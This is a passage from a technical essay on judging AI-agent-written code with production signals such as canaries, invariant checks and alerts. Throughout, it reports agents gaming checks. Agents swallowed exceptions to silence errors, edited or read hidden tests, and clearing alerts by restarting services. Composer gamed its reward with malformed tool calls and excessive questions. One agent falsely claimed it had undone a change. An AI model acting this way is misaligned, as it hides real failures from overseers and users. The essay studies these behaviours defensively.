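The same system had other checks that couldn't fail. Some searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own source. A summary counted checks that failed but not checks that crashed, so it reported that all invariants held even though some checks had never finished. Diagnostic tools returned nothing because the operating system had denied them access, and the monitoring recorded this as normal.

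Wu's study covers one system with one operator, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. Claude also helped to build the system, investigate its incidents and write the paper. The case of the empty checks depends less on anyone's judgement, and Wu has published the code and incident reports.

A team can test a runtime check by deliberately adding data that it should flag, much as mutation testing evaluates a test suite by introducing bugs into the code. For the shop's invariant, the team adds a confirmed order with no ledger entry to a copy of the production data and confirms that the check reports it. The team then tries an order with two entries, and one with a single entry for the wrong amount. The check misses the wrong amount because it only counts entries, so the team finds a gap in the condition as well as testing the code.

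The team should also confirm that the alert reaches a person. Wu describes a nine-hour outage during which three separate alarms failed. One failed because a filter meant to limit messages at night also blocked emergency messages.

A check that works today can later pass without testing anything. Suppose a check looks for confirmed orders without a payment, and an agent renames the status of successful orders from "confirmed" to "accepted". The check then finds no confirmed orders and passes. To guard against this, the check can report how many orders it examined and fail if the number is far below the expected 60,000 a minute. The team can also add a marked test order without a payment every day and raise an alarm if the check doesn't report it.

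Engineers can also inject faults into the surrounding system instead of planting bad data. Brooker and Desai report that Amazon ran 733 fault-injection experiments before its 2024 Prime Day sale. They cite a 2014 study of distributed systems in which mishandled nonfatal errors triggered 92% of the catastrophic failures. The ledger timeout is an error of this kind. If the team forces one timeout, the agent's code confirms an order without a payment on the first attempt, instead of after about 10,000 ordinary orders. The metrics still look normal, so somebody has to compare the result with the specification. Brooker and Desai say this comparison catches many more bugs than looking for errors in metrics and logs. If the code is correct, however, a forced timeout won't produce a violation for the check to detect, so the team still needs to plant bad data to show that the check works.

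### Finding the missing payments

For the order service, a separate process can check the invariant by running this database query every minute:

```sql
SELECT o.id, COUNT(l.order_id) AS entries
FROM confirmed_orders o
LEFT JOIN ledger_entries l ON l.order_id = o.id
WHERE o.confirmed_at >= :start AND o.confirmed_at < :end
GROUP BY o.id
HAVING COUNT(l.order_id) <> 1;
```

The query lists every order placed in a given minute that doesn't have exactly one ledger entry. The process waits a minute before checking so that late entries have time to arrive.

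On a 1% canary, the first missing payment occurs after about 17 minutes on average, and within 50 minutes in 95% of cases. The condition allows no violations, so a single one is enough to stop the release, and the team needs no control group or statistical test. The query also lists the orders that need correcting.

This check works only because someone thought of the right condition. An agent that considers ledger timeouts harmless might instead check that every ledger entry belongs to a confirmed order. That check is useful when the ledger records a payment but its reply gets lost. The old code then tells the customer that the order failed, and the check reveals the stray payment. But it still passes when a confirmed order has no payment.

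The person who writes the condition therefore needs to understand the shop independently of the agent's code. An accountant could state the condition without reading any code, since every sale should match a payment. Another AI model might also suggest it if given the business rules but not the order service's code or tests. The check needs independent data too. If it relied on the order service to mark orders as paid, it would accept the agent's mistake. The query instead counts ledger entries, which the order service can't create merely by reporting success.

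## Whether agents can game or quiet production signals

The ledger query uses data from a separate system, but the objective and the canary count response codes that the order service itself sets. Whether production evidence is harder to game than a test suite therefore depends on which parts of each check the agent can read, edit or supply with data.

### What the agent can reach

Many teams keep their alert rules and canary settings in the same repository as the program, so that engineers can review changes to them the same way they review code. A coding agent that works in the repository can then edit the alert rules and canary settings as well as the code. The table assumes the agent can read and edit everything in the repository and can start a release, but has no direct access to production machines.

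| Check | Can the agent read it? | Can the agent edit it? | Can the agent predict its inputs? | Can the agent retry cheaply? | Does the code under judgement produce the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Yes | Yes, unless the files are read-only | Yes, the test files contain them | Yes, within minutes | Partly: the code gives the results, the tests give the expected ones |
| Service-level objective | If its settings are in the repository | If its settings are in the repository | Only in outline | No, each attempt is a release | Mostly: the load balancer counts, but the code picks the response code |
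| Canary release | If its settings are in the repository | If its settings are in the repository | Only in outline | Not very: each attempt takes time and affects customers | Partly: the old code produces the control's figures |
| Shadow deployment | If its settings are in the repository | If its settings are in the repository | Only in outline | Fairly, since no customer sees the answers | Partly: the old code produces the reference answers |
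| Invariant asserted in the program | Yes | Yes | Only in outline | No, each attempt is a release | Mostly: the program supplies the values and runs the check |
| Invariant checked by a separate process | Only with access to the checker | Only with permission | Only in outline | No, each attempt is a release | Partly: the service records the orders, the ledger records the payments |

Every production check has less predictable inputs than the tests and is harder to retry. Whether the agent can edit a check depends mostly on where the team keeps it. The weak point is the source of the data, because teams usually measure a service-level objective using the response codes that the program itself returns.

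### The case that production is harder to game

An agent can't prepare answers for orders that customers haven't placed yet. The C compiler in SpecBench that looked up precomputed outputs would have failed on the first program a real user gave it. In the same benchmark, Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between agents' scores on the visible and hidden tests grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Live traffic is therefore most useful for large programs, where tests of separate features are least reliable. However, customers' orders don't come with correct answers as the hidden tests did, so the team still needs some way to judge the outputs.

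Checks that the agent can't see are also harder to game. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents in ImpossibleBench, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents solved fewer of the ordinary tasks because they had lost useful feedback. Read-only tests preserved that feedback and worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests.

Hiding a check works only if the agent can't reach it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a run in which the hidden tests and a correct solution were readable from the agent's workspace. The agent found them and submitted the solution as its own. The paper recommends running hidden tests in a separate environment that the agent can't read. The same reasoning applies to a canary whose pass threshold is in a settings file next to the code.

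Production also allows fewer attempts than testing. An agent whose tests take two minutes can try 30 versions in an hour, while a team that gives each canary 24 minutes can try two. This limit may reduce cheating only modestly. Across the models that Zhong and colleagues tested, allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% and the average success rate on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%.

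Retries do more damage when a check catches a defect only some of the time. Even a perfect check for missing payments finds none in about 24% of the order service's 24-minute canaries. If an agent treats a failed canary as a fluke and releases the same code again, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes is 1 − 0.76^*k*, which is about 75% after five attempts and 94% after ten. An agent can do this without intending to deceive anyone. In the FEATUREARC study, agents declared most of their failing tests unrelated to the change and rarely checked. The team can limit retries or combine the evidence from all attempts at the same change.

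### The case that production is easier to quiet

When a ledger timeout raised an exception in the old order service, the function didn't catch it, so it reached the web framework, the general-purpose code that receives requests and sends responses. The framework recorded an error and returned a 5xx status code, which the load balancer counted. The objective, the canary comparison and any tool that groups error messages all used the resulting data.

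The agent's `except` branch swallows the exception, so all of these signals disappear. A team that sees a service meeting its objective, a clean canary and an empty error log may think it has three pieces of evidence, but it has only one, because the same few lines of code determine all three.

Fewer errors can also be a real improvement. Suppose that the agent had made the service repeat a timed-out write once. If timeouts are independent, both attempts would time out for 1 order in 100 million, or about one a day, so customers would see almost no errors. The team's dashboards would look practically the same as they do for the version that loses 8,640 payments a day. (Repeating the write could also record some payments twice.)

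An agent can weaken an alert while doing what somebody asked. Suppose an engineer tells it to fix an alert that fires too often, and it raises the one-hour burn-rate threshold from 14.4 to 30. This changes one number in a settings file and breaks no test. If 2% of orders then fail, the burn rate is 20, which is too low to trigger the one-hour rule. The six-hour rule pages someone after 108 minutes, when about 130,000 orders have failed. With the old threshold, the one-hour rule would have paged someone after 43 minutes, when about 52,000 had failed.

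Tests seldom run error-handling code either. Moran found that existing tests missed 81.0% of the Python lines that agents added inside try-catch blocks, which catch exceptions. The figure for Java was 86.0%, but it rests on only 43 lines. The Python tests also missed most of the agents' other lines, though a smaller share. Many of these handlers therefore run for the first time when a real failure occurs in production.

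### How agents write logs

Logs are the telemetry that agents most directly control. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) compared 4,550 agent pull requests with 3,276 human ones in 81 open-source repositories. Agents changed logging statements in a smaller share of their pull requests than humans did in 45 (58.4%) of the 77 repositories that had any logging changes, and in a larger share in 29. In a typical repository, agents changed logging about 16% less often than humans.

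This result is weaker evidence of missing telemetry than it appears. The measure combines added, modified and deleted statements, so a low figure could mean that agents don't add logs to new code or that they don't change existing logs. The researchers found logging statements by searching for standard patterns, which miss a project's own logging functions, and they didn't study metrics or traces.

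Where both agents and humans changed logging, agents made about 30% more logging changes per 1,000 changed lines. Most of this difference arises because agents' pull requests were smaller, and small pull requests tend to contain more logging per line whoever writes them. Among pull requests of more than 2,500 lines, the two medians were nearly equal, at 1.64 and 1.59 logging changes per 1,000 lines.

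Agents often ignored requests about logging, but the sample is small. Ouatiti and colleagues could see written instructions for 1,308 agent pull requests, and only 61 of those had an instruction about logs. Their headline figure, a 67% failure to comply, matches the 10 of 15 requests in task descriptions that agents did not follow. Another 36 pull requests were covered by a general instruction file that asked for logs, and 3 of them complied. Some agents may not have received the file, and a rule such as "log all errors" may not have applied to every change. In the other 10 pull requests, all from one project, agents were told to remove debugging statements before finishing. All 10 complied, possibly because the agents had never added any.

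Humans made 72.5% of the later changes to logging in agents' pull requests, which the researchers describe as a hidden maintenance burden. People still do most of the repair work, but this doesn't mean that agents' logs need more repair than humans' logs do. Among pull requests that introduced logging changes, later commits revised the logging in 81.6% of those written by humans and 77.2% of those written by agents.

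In more than half of the repositories studied, agents and humans placed a nearly identical share of their logging statements inside try-catch blocks, which is evidence against the idea that agents habitually silence errors. However, the comparison covers only existing logging statements, so it leaves out error handlers that log nothing. The agents also ran on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are well behind current ones.

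### Swallowed exceptions

In the preprint *AIRA*, Parris (2026) looked for the handlers themselves, using a scanner of the same name. The scanner searches code for 15 kinds of pattern, most of which can hide a failure. Its first check is for code that returns success after a critical operation has failed. In Parris's example, the code catches the exception from a failed write, logs a warning and returns "ok", which is very close to the order service's defect.

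Parris scanned 955 files attributed to AI and 955 files by humans, matched by programming language and size.

| | AI-attributed files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity findings per file, all languages | 0.435 | 0.242 |
| JavaScript | 0.682 | 0.367 |
| Python | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| TypeScript | 0.319 | 0.224 |
| Failures of the exception-handling check | 263 | 185 |
| Failures of the background-task check | 80 | 96 |

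The AI-attributed files had 1.8 times as many high-severity findings as the human-written files, and the gap was largest for exception handling. The human-written files did worse on background tasks, which a program starts without checking whether they finish. Several other checks gave similar results for both groups. These mixed results make it less likely that the scanner flags everything in AI-written files.

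The ratio is provisional for several reasons. Parris is the only author, and he built the scanner after noticing the pattern in his own projects. He warns that not every flagged pattern is a defect, since it is sometimes right for a program to continue after a failure. The high-severity category also includes patterns that don't hide failures, such as repeated writes with no protection against duplicates. The two groups were matched by language and size but may still contain different kinds of software, and programs that call many outside services need more error handling.

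The result also varied between his samples. In an earlier pilot with 300 files in each group, the overall ratio was 1.32, and AI and human Python were about equal. Human-written TypeScript looked worse than the AI's until Parris found a single file had produced 22 of the 32 human findings.

Parris suggests that training causes the pattern. People who rate a model's code penalise a crash more heavily than a plausible wrong result, so the model may learn to write programs that keep running. He doesn't test this and leaves the obvious experiment, comparing a model before and after training on human feedback, to future work.

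The nearest thing to an independent check is *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), which analysed 302,579 commits by five AI coding tools in public repositories. Standard code-analysis programs found that these commits had introduced 484,366 issues. The most common, with 41,374 cases (8.5%), was broad exception handling, where a handler catches every kind of error. In one case, Claude Code changed how ArchiveBox, a popular program for saving web pages, loads its metadata. If the file can't be read, the new code ignores the error.

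Two researchers inspected a sample of the issues and judged about 86% of them real. The study therefore gives good evidence that agents often write broad handlers. But it does not compare agents' code with human code, and a handler that catches every error can still report each one. The order service's handler also would not count as broad, because it names the one exception it ignores.

Other sources disagree or are hard to compare:

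- Columbia DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) lists exception and error handling among nine recurring problems in more than 15 applications that its researchers built with five coding tools. It has no human comparison either.
- *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) found fewer bugs overall in solutions by language models than in human ones. These were self-contained Python exercises, which rarely involve a service that can time out, and the model's solutions to the hardest ones sometimes had structural faults that the human ones lacked.
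- Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?* (2026) reports that AI pull requests were almost twice as likely to check for errors. That would contradict Parris, but the sentence appears in a list of things that AI code does badly, so the authors may have meant the opposite.

Agents clearly write code that hides failures, but it is still uncertain how much more often they do so than people. Parris's ratio of 1.8 is an early estimate.

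### Accident and intent

In most of these cases, the likeliest explanation is that the agent, while completing its task, accidentally removed a signal that somebody will later need. Deliberate evasion is a separate concern. It includes measurement tampering, which *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) defines as an AI system manipulating several measurements to create an illusion of good results instead of achieving the desired outcome. The order service's `except` branch would look the same whether the quieting was accidental or deliberate. If Parris is right about training, the branch would also count as gaming in the sense used here, even without any intent on the agent's part.

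Agents have many chances to quiet production signals by accident during ordinary work. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 issues that users had reported on the GitHub pages of coding tools and models. Agents that couldn't complete a task often suppressed errors or claimed success without support when they should have stopped. More than 65% of the incidents occurred during bug fixing or during setup and configuration, when an agent is likely to edit error handlers and alert settings. These figures don't show how often such incidents happen, because users report failures but not successes.

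A team can reduce the pressure on an agent by giving it an acceptable way to stop. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a human. On one set of impossible tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. In the order service, an agent could similarly report that it doesn't know what the shop wants to happen after a timeout. But this helps only when the agent recognises the problem, and an agent that considers ledger timeouts harmless won't flag them.

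### Measuring from outside

The usual advice is to collect evidence somewhere the agent's code doesn't control. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that diagnose and repair faulty services, does this. It checks repairs by measuring how many user requests succeed at the client and by inspecting the running processes and their cluster, so an agent can't pass just by declaring the fault fixed.

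Measurement at the client or the load balancer detects crashes, slow responses and returned errors even if the program logs nothing, but it can't detect a false report of success like the order service's. The client isn't always independent either, because the same agent may have written the page that reports the customer's experience.

One advantage of outside probes is that another team can write them and decide what counts as success. But a probe places too few orders to encounter rare failures quickly, and its orders are more predictable than those of customers, as in an ordinary test.

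### Ownership and review

A team can also give other people control of the alert settings. Permissions must enforce this, because written instructions are unreliable. In one incident that Al Hasan and Biswas describe, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code and leave existing code alone. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then falsely reported that it had undone the change. If the file had required somebody else's approval, the agent couldn't have changed it alone.

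Under separate ownership, an engineer who adds a feature has to wait for the owners to add an alert, and the owners have to understand a service they don't work on. Separate ownership also protects only the alert rule, so a strict limit on error responses won't catch failures that the agent's code no longer reports as errors. The owners can at least require an alert when a metric stops arriving, which would catch an agent that renamed or deleted it.

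Reviewing every change to telemetry is a broader safeguard, and the workload looks manageable. In the sample that Ouatiti and colleagues studied, 20.7% of agent pull requests changed logging. At that rate, a team with 60 releases a day would have about 12 to review. But this review would miss the order service's defect, because the agent's edit only adds a `try` and an `except` and leaves every log statement, metric and alert in place. The review has to cover error handling as well, because uncaught exceptions also serve as telemetry, even though nobody wrote them for that purpose.

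Reviewers may also not look at what an agent changed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which 61.4% of agent pull requests had no record of human review, although people may have read a few of these without commenting. Ouatiti and colleagues found review comments about logging on only 2.18% of agent pull requests, almost exactly the rate for human pull requests, and automated tools wrote about three-quarters of those comments.

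AI reviewers may also miss swallowed exceptions. Parris gave a language model three files that his scanner had already checked. The scanner had reported 7 failed checks in one file and 8 in another, and the model passed all of those checks. On the third file, the model agreed with 5 of the scanner's 7 failures. The test covered only one model and three files, and some of the scanner's findings may have been wrong, but it gives teams a reason not to rely on a second model to catch swallowed exceptions.

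Ouatiti and colleagues recommend automated rules that block a change if it lacks the required logging. Such a rule works the same way every time, and one that forbids empty handlers would stop the order service's edit. The agent might then write this:

```python
    except LedgerTimeout:
        log.warning("Ledger write timed out")
```

The new version satisfies the rule, but the function still returns success. It is an improvement, though, because the service now logs 8,640 warnings a day. Someone has to create an alert for them and know that this warning means a lost payment, when most warnings in the log probably mean very little.

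The shop can also detect the false success codes by comparing the load balancer's count of successful responses to order requests with the ledger's count of payments. The agent's code keeps neither count. Each false confirmation adds one to the load balancer's count and nothing to the ledger's, so the gap grows by about 360 an hour unless duplicate payments offset it. A few hundred orders may be in progress at any moment, which is enough to hide a single minute's difference of six but not the growth over several hours.

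## What happens when production outcomes become the agent's reward

A team that compares the load balancer's count with the ledger's is using production data to judge code. The same data can also shape the agent that writes the code. A team might tell an agent to keep editing until an alert clears, or a company might train a model to write code that gets better production figures. In both cases the signal becomes the agent's target, and wherever the signal differs from what the team wants, the agent can succeed by satisfying only the signal.

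### How a target loses its value as evidence

Suppose that the shop scores each version of the order service by its error responses. An agent can handle a ledger timeout in three ways:

| Response to a timeout | Error responses per day | Missing payments per day |
|---|---|---|
| Return an error | 8,640 | 0 |
| Repeat the write once, then return an error | About 1 | 0 |
| Ignore the timeout | 0 | 8,640 |

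The worst version, which ignores the timeout, gets the best score, but the error count can still help in judging code if agents rarely write that version. Suppose 20% of an agent's versions repeat the write, 2% ignore the timeout and the rest return an error. Only the first two groups have almost no errors, so a version with almost no errors is sound 91% of the time (20 out of 22).

Suppose a company uses the count to set the reward in reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a numerical score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The company also gives a small bonus for short solutions, so ignoring the timeout scores slightly higher than repeating the write. If each update multiplies the odds of ignoring rather than repeating by 1.5, then after ten updates only 15% of versions with almost no errors are sound. The count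 still measures the same thing, but training has changed what kind of code produces a low count.

Selection can have a similar effect without any training. If the agent writes 50 versions and the team keeps the one with the fewest errors, there is a 64% chance that at least one version ignores the timeout, and no other version can have fewer errors than that one. The search procedure in SpecBench similarly selected a table of precomputed outputs over a genuine compiler.

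### Cursor's five-hour loop

The code editor company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on its customers' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method.

Coding models usually train in simulated sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes sessions that imitate the real editor and its tools as closely as possible. But a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. The model can also sometimes recognise a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that when it does, Composer tries tricks to get a better reward. Training on real sessions avoids both problems.

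Each training cycle has five steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of the model.
2. Cursor's data systems turn these interactions, which contain billions of tokens (words or parts of words), into rewards.
3. The training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its evaluations, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
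5. If the evaluations show no significant deterioration, Cursor deploys the new version and collects reactions to it.

The cycle takes about five hours. The speed matters because training works best on data from the version it is adjusting. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on data from older versions is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results.

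| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long users wait) | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but the post gives no starting values, sample sizes or margins of error. If the percentages are relative and 80% of edits persisted before, 81.8% would persist afterwards. Cursor also doesn't list its rewards. If they include the reactions measured in the test, the test mainly shows that training improved what it rewarded, which is weaker evidence that the code improved.

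An edit can stay in the codebase because it is right or because nobody has noticed that it is wrong. The order service's `except` branch would score well on the first two measures, because the engineer who asked for better error handling would see fewer errors, keep the edit and have no reason to complain.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the structured requests a model uses to read a file or run a command. A malformed call does nothing, and Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained one. Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by making malformed calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

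A simplified reward shows why this paid. Suppose that a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and the model has a probability *p* of succeeding. Then

expected reward of a real attempt = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

If *p* is 0.3, a real attempt earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Discarding broken calls from the training data doesn't reward them, but it doesn't penalise them either. Because training does make failed attempts less likely, broken calls can make up a growing share of the model's behaviour on hard tasks.

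Discarding tasks with broken calls also inflates the average reward. Suppose the model succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and fails on 40, earning 1 for each success and -1 for each failure, for an average of 0.2. If it makes a broken call on 30 of the 40 tasks it would otherwise fail, the average over the remaining 70 rises to 0.71, although it has completed no more tasks.

Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the simplified version, a broken call now earns −1, so a real attempt with any chance of success earns more on average. The post doesn't say how the engineers discovered the behaviour.

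The other case was harder to define as misbehaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor couldn't simply penalise every question, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the incentive to ask never reversed, which Jackson and colleagues attribute to a quirk in the reward, and without a fix the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. The engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate. They haven't published the new formula.

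This case complicates the advice to give agents an acceptable way to stop. In ImpossibleBench, letting agents flag a task for a human greatly reduced GPT-5's cheating. But a model that trains with such an option and isn't penalized for using it may learn to use it on any task that looks difficult.

### Is gaming harder to get away with in production?

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is a bigger risk in real-time training than in simulated training, but harder to get away with. The risk is bigger because the model can exploit any part of the production system, from the way the editor collects data to the rules that turn the data into rewards. With the broken tool calls, for example, the model exploited a rule for cleaning data. Cheating in a simulation just raises the model's score, but real users have work to finish and notice when the model doesn't help, so each attempt at gaming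 reveals a flaw in the system that can be fixed.

Cursor's experience only partly supports the second half of this argument. Monitoring revealed the excess of questions, and Cursor doesn't mention any complaints from users. Engineers can monitor simulated training too. During Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor noticed that the model had started writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal tool. Cursor added rewards to correct such habits when necessary.

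Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes more elaborate gaming in simulated training. For some tasks, Cursor removed a feature from a codebase, asked the model to write it again, and calculated the reward from the project's tests. On one task, the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out its format and recovered the description of a deleted function. On another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor found both cases with AI agents used as monitoring tools, so high scores in simulated training can be checked for gaming.

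Users are most likely to expose gaming that annoys them, such as broken calls or constant questions. They offer little protection against code that looks finished but is wrong. Jackson and colleagues write that raising the reward improves the model by definition if the reward "truly captures what users want", but it may not. If a trick pleased users, Cursor's measures would record it as an improvement. The claim also comes from the company that sells the model, and the two published cases are ones it caught, so they don't show how many it missed.

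The timing of the feedback limits what users can judge. Users typically react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour, perhaps before the code has reached production. If an edit causes missing payments that an accountant discovers 30 days later, Cursor could have deployed 144 newer versions of the model by then. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but more informative, because users will judge a complete result. That feedback would still be a user's judgement of the work, not a measurement of how the software behaves later.

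### Rewards from shipped code

A company could instead wait and reward the model for how its code behaves in production. The reward would then be closer to what customers experience, but it would be hard to assign to the right release. A shop with 60 releases a day makes 1,800 in 30 days, and the trainer would have to work out which one caused payments to go missing. Error responses and alerts, the quickest production measures, are easier to assign, but using them as the reward favours an agent that hides its errors.

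The ledger check would be a better reward because ignoring a timeout would lower it. But an agent rewarded only for avoiding confirmed orders without payments could reject every order, for the same reason Composer asked too many questions. The shop would also have to reward completed orders, then check what other behaviour the combination encouraged.

### Agents that repair incidents

Some agents already pursue production signals directly. During an incident, they read alerts, metrics and logs, find the likely cause and change the running system. An agent that keeps trying fixes until an alert clears is optimising for that signal, even without further training, and it can succeed by removing only the symptom.

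The clearest live example comes from ITBench, a benchmark that simulates failures in cloud software. *SREGym* reports that an agent can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting the failing copies of a service, which clears the alert without fixing the defect. Stratus, an agent built for such incidents, passed eight problems this way. The simulated faults didn't return because the program that injected them failed to recognise the restarted copies. A wrong setting or a damaged disk would normally survive a restart, so restarting might clear a real alert only briefly.

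SREGym's own checks don't rely on alerts, but the agents it tested still often repaired failures without understanding them. When their first diagnosis was wrong, they repaired 22% to 62% of the failures, depending on the agent, the model and whether unrelated disturbances were present, compared with 68% to 89% after a correct diagnosis. Some agents applied a standard remedy for a familiar symptom. Others saw that the failure persisted and tried something else, which is a reasonable way to work, so these successes don't show that the agents only hid symptoms.

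The agents understood less about failures with two interacting causes. In one problem, a service gave up on each internal request after 50 milliseconds and retried it up to 30 times, so 3,000 requests a second could become as many as 93,000 attempts a second. A brief shortage of processor time started a flood of retries that continued after the shortage ended. Problems of this type also have a limit on computing resources that produces no error of its own. Agents usually found the bad application setting, and sometimes restored the service by correcting it and restarting the affected programs. None identified how the setting and the limit interacted, so none could have explained why the service had become vulnerable.

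Agents do much worse when incidents overlap. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods, nine of them based on language models, on services that received about 60 faults in an hour. Some faults came from code changes that had passed the service's unit tests. Each fault lasted 4 to 12 minutes, and the agents could act every two minutes. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before the benchmark removed them. Four methods left users with 24% to 51% more failed or slow requests than if nobody had acted when they used the model Kimi K2.5, but reduced the damage when they used GPT-5.6 Luna. The fault rate was deliberately extreme, and each run had a budget of less than $8, so the results don't estimate ordinary performance.

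Tian and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's measures could also serve as training targets. The score gives a third of the credit for linking a fault to its alerts, a third for then locating the cause, and a third for then repairing it. One agent, Orbit, running on Kimi K2.5, scored 25.6 out of 100 without correctly locating or repairing anything, while the best score was 41.3. As faults accumulated, Orbit went from 13 incident reports per turn to 152. Nobody had trained it on the score, but training could encourage the same behaviour, since filing reports is the easiest way to earn credit.

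The rule for crediting repairs also has a gap. The benchmark usually counts a fault as repaired when the agent has acted on an affected service and a check for the symptom returns to normal and stays there. An agent that names the right cause and then suppresses the symptom could therefore get full marks, although the benchmark usefully withholds repair credit if the agent hasn't located the cause. With so few repairs of any kind, the published results can't show how often agents would exploit the gap. *SREGym* also describes a planned version for reinforcement learning, where its direct checks of the system would make a better target than alerts.

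Work on security flaws gives more direct evidence that automated checks can miss superficial repairs. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) report in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* that repair agents tend towards shallow edits that stop the observed crash but leave the defect. They compared their own agent, Kumushi, with OpenAI's Codex on 178 flaws in C and C++ programs. They found no significant difference between the two agents using three automated checks, which replayed the input that caused the crash, ran the project's tests, and tried variations of that input.

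Experts then compared the patches without knowing which agent had written them. On the 144 flaws where both patches had passed the basic checks, the experts preferred Kumushi's patch in 68 and Codex's in 39, and judged 37 pairs equal. They also found that more of Codex's patches were superficial. The agents were repairing reproducible crashes offline, not handling live incidents, but the checks, like a cleared alert, could only show that the known symptom was gone.

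There is no solid estimate of how often incident-repair agents in production remove an alert without fixing its cause. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of published research, describes several such systems. One, XiHe, assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in 12 months and reduced the time needed to find root causes by 25.8%. Another, DualLane, had a 7.1% rate of errors caused by the agent after more than a year of use. The results in the survey cover accuracy, speed, errors and user satisfaction, but none gives the share of repairs that removed an alert and left its cause. Every production report came from the operator that had built the agent, and the survey found no independent replication.

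### The order service's alert as a task

The order service's defect could easily have started as an incident repair. Suppose the shop had set the stricter target of 99.999%, so the old code's timeouts triggered an alert. An agent reads the logs, correctly traces the errors to `LedgerTimeout` in `place_order`, and adds the `except` branch. The errors stop.

Stratus ends a repair when the alert has cleared, user requests no longer return error codes, and the system's components are healthy. Together these checks are stronger than any one of them, but the agent's order code passes all three.

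Asking the agent to reproduce the failure may not help. *Linglong Agent Service* (2026) describes a system that prompts its agent for a small reproduction that fails before the patch and passes afterwards. For the order service, the agent could force a ledger timeout and check whether `place_order` raises an exception. The old code fails this check and the new code passes it. The paper warns that if an error stops appearing, that doesn't prove it was fixed, partly because something may be suppressing it.

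The shop could instead end the task with a check that forces a timeout and requires that the customer either sees an error or has a confirmed order with exactly one payment in the ledger. The `except` branch fails this check. The old code already passes it, so the agent can infer that returning an error was acceptable and that the alert's target may need to change instead.

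## Defects that production signals show late or never

If the shop forces a ledger timeout before release, it finds the order service's defect without harming any customers. Canaries and alerts usually reveal a defect only after it has affected real orders. The number of failures by then is roughly

failed requests ≈ traffic × exposed share × failure rate × time to detect and roll back

Suppose a service receives 1,000 orders per second, a new version fails 20% of the orders it handles, and the team needs ten minutes to notice and restore the old version. With a 5% canary, 6,000 orders fail (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 600), compared with 120,000 in a full release.

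A smaller canary reduces only the harm done after detection, because it also takes longer to reveal the defect. If the team's check needs 50 failures, it takes 5 seconds on a 5% canary and 25 seconds on a 1% canary, but 50 customers lose their orders either way. Here the response takes up nearly all of the ten minutes, so a smaller canary does help, but a faster response helps more. With an automatic rollback that takes 30 seconds, only about 350 orders fail on the 5% canary. For a defect that affects 1 order in 10,000, the same check takes almost three hours on a 5% canary, and nearly all the harm happens before detection.

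The formula works when all failures cost about the same and the harm stops once the old version returns. Many failures aren't like that.

### Harm that rollback can't undo

Suppose an agent edits a shop's refund code so that it sends amounts in pence to a payment provider that expects pounds. A customer who should get £20 back receives £2,000. Rolling back the change prevents further overpayments, but the shop still has to ask customers to return the money, and some won't.

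A canary limits how many requests the new version handles, but usually not how much data it can access. A 1% canary typically uses the same database as the rest of the service. If an agent writes a job to delete abandoned orders and gets the condition wrong, a single run on one canary machine could delete every order in the database.

The shop can restore deleted or corrupted data from a backup, but a six-hour-old backup lacks the orders from the last 21.6 million requests. If the corruption began before the shop made its oldest backup, every backup may contain it. Other systems may have acted on the wrong data, for example by sending parcels to the wrong addresses. A leak is harder still to fix, because the shop can't retrieve copies that a stranger has made. For code that can delete, corrupt or leak data, the team needs to know the most harm one request can do, which a failure rate doesn't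 measure.

Database migrations, which change how a database stores its data, can also make the rollback fail. Suppose the migration for the new order code replaces each customer's name field with separate fields for first name and surname. If the team restores the old code an hour later, that code will try to read a field that no longer exists.

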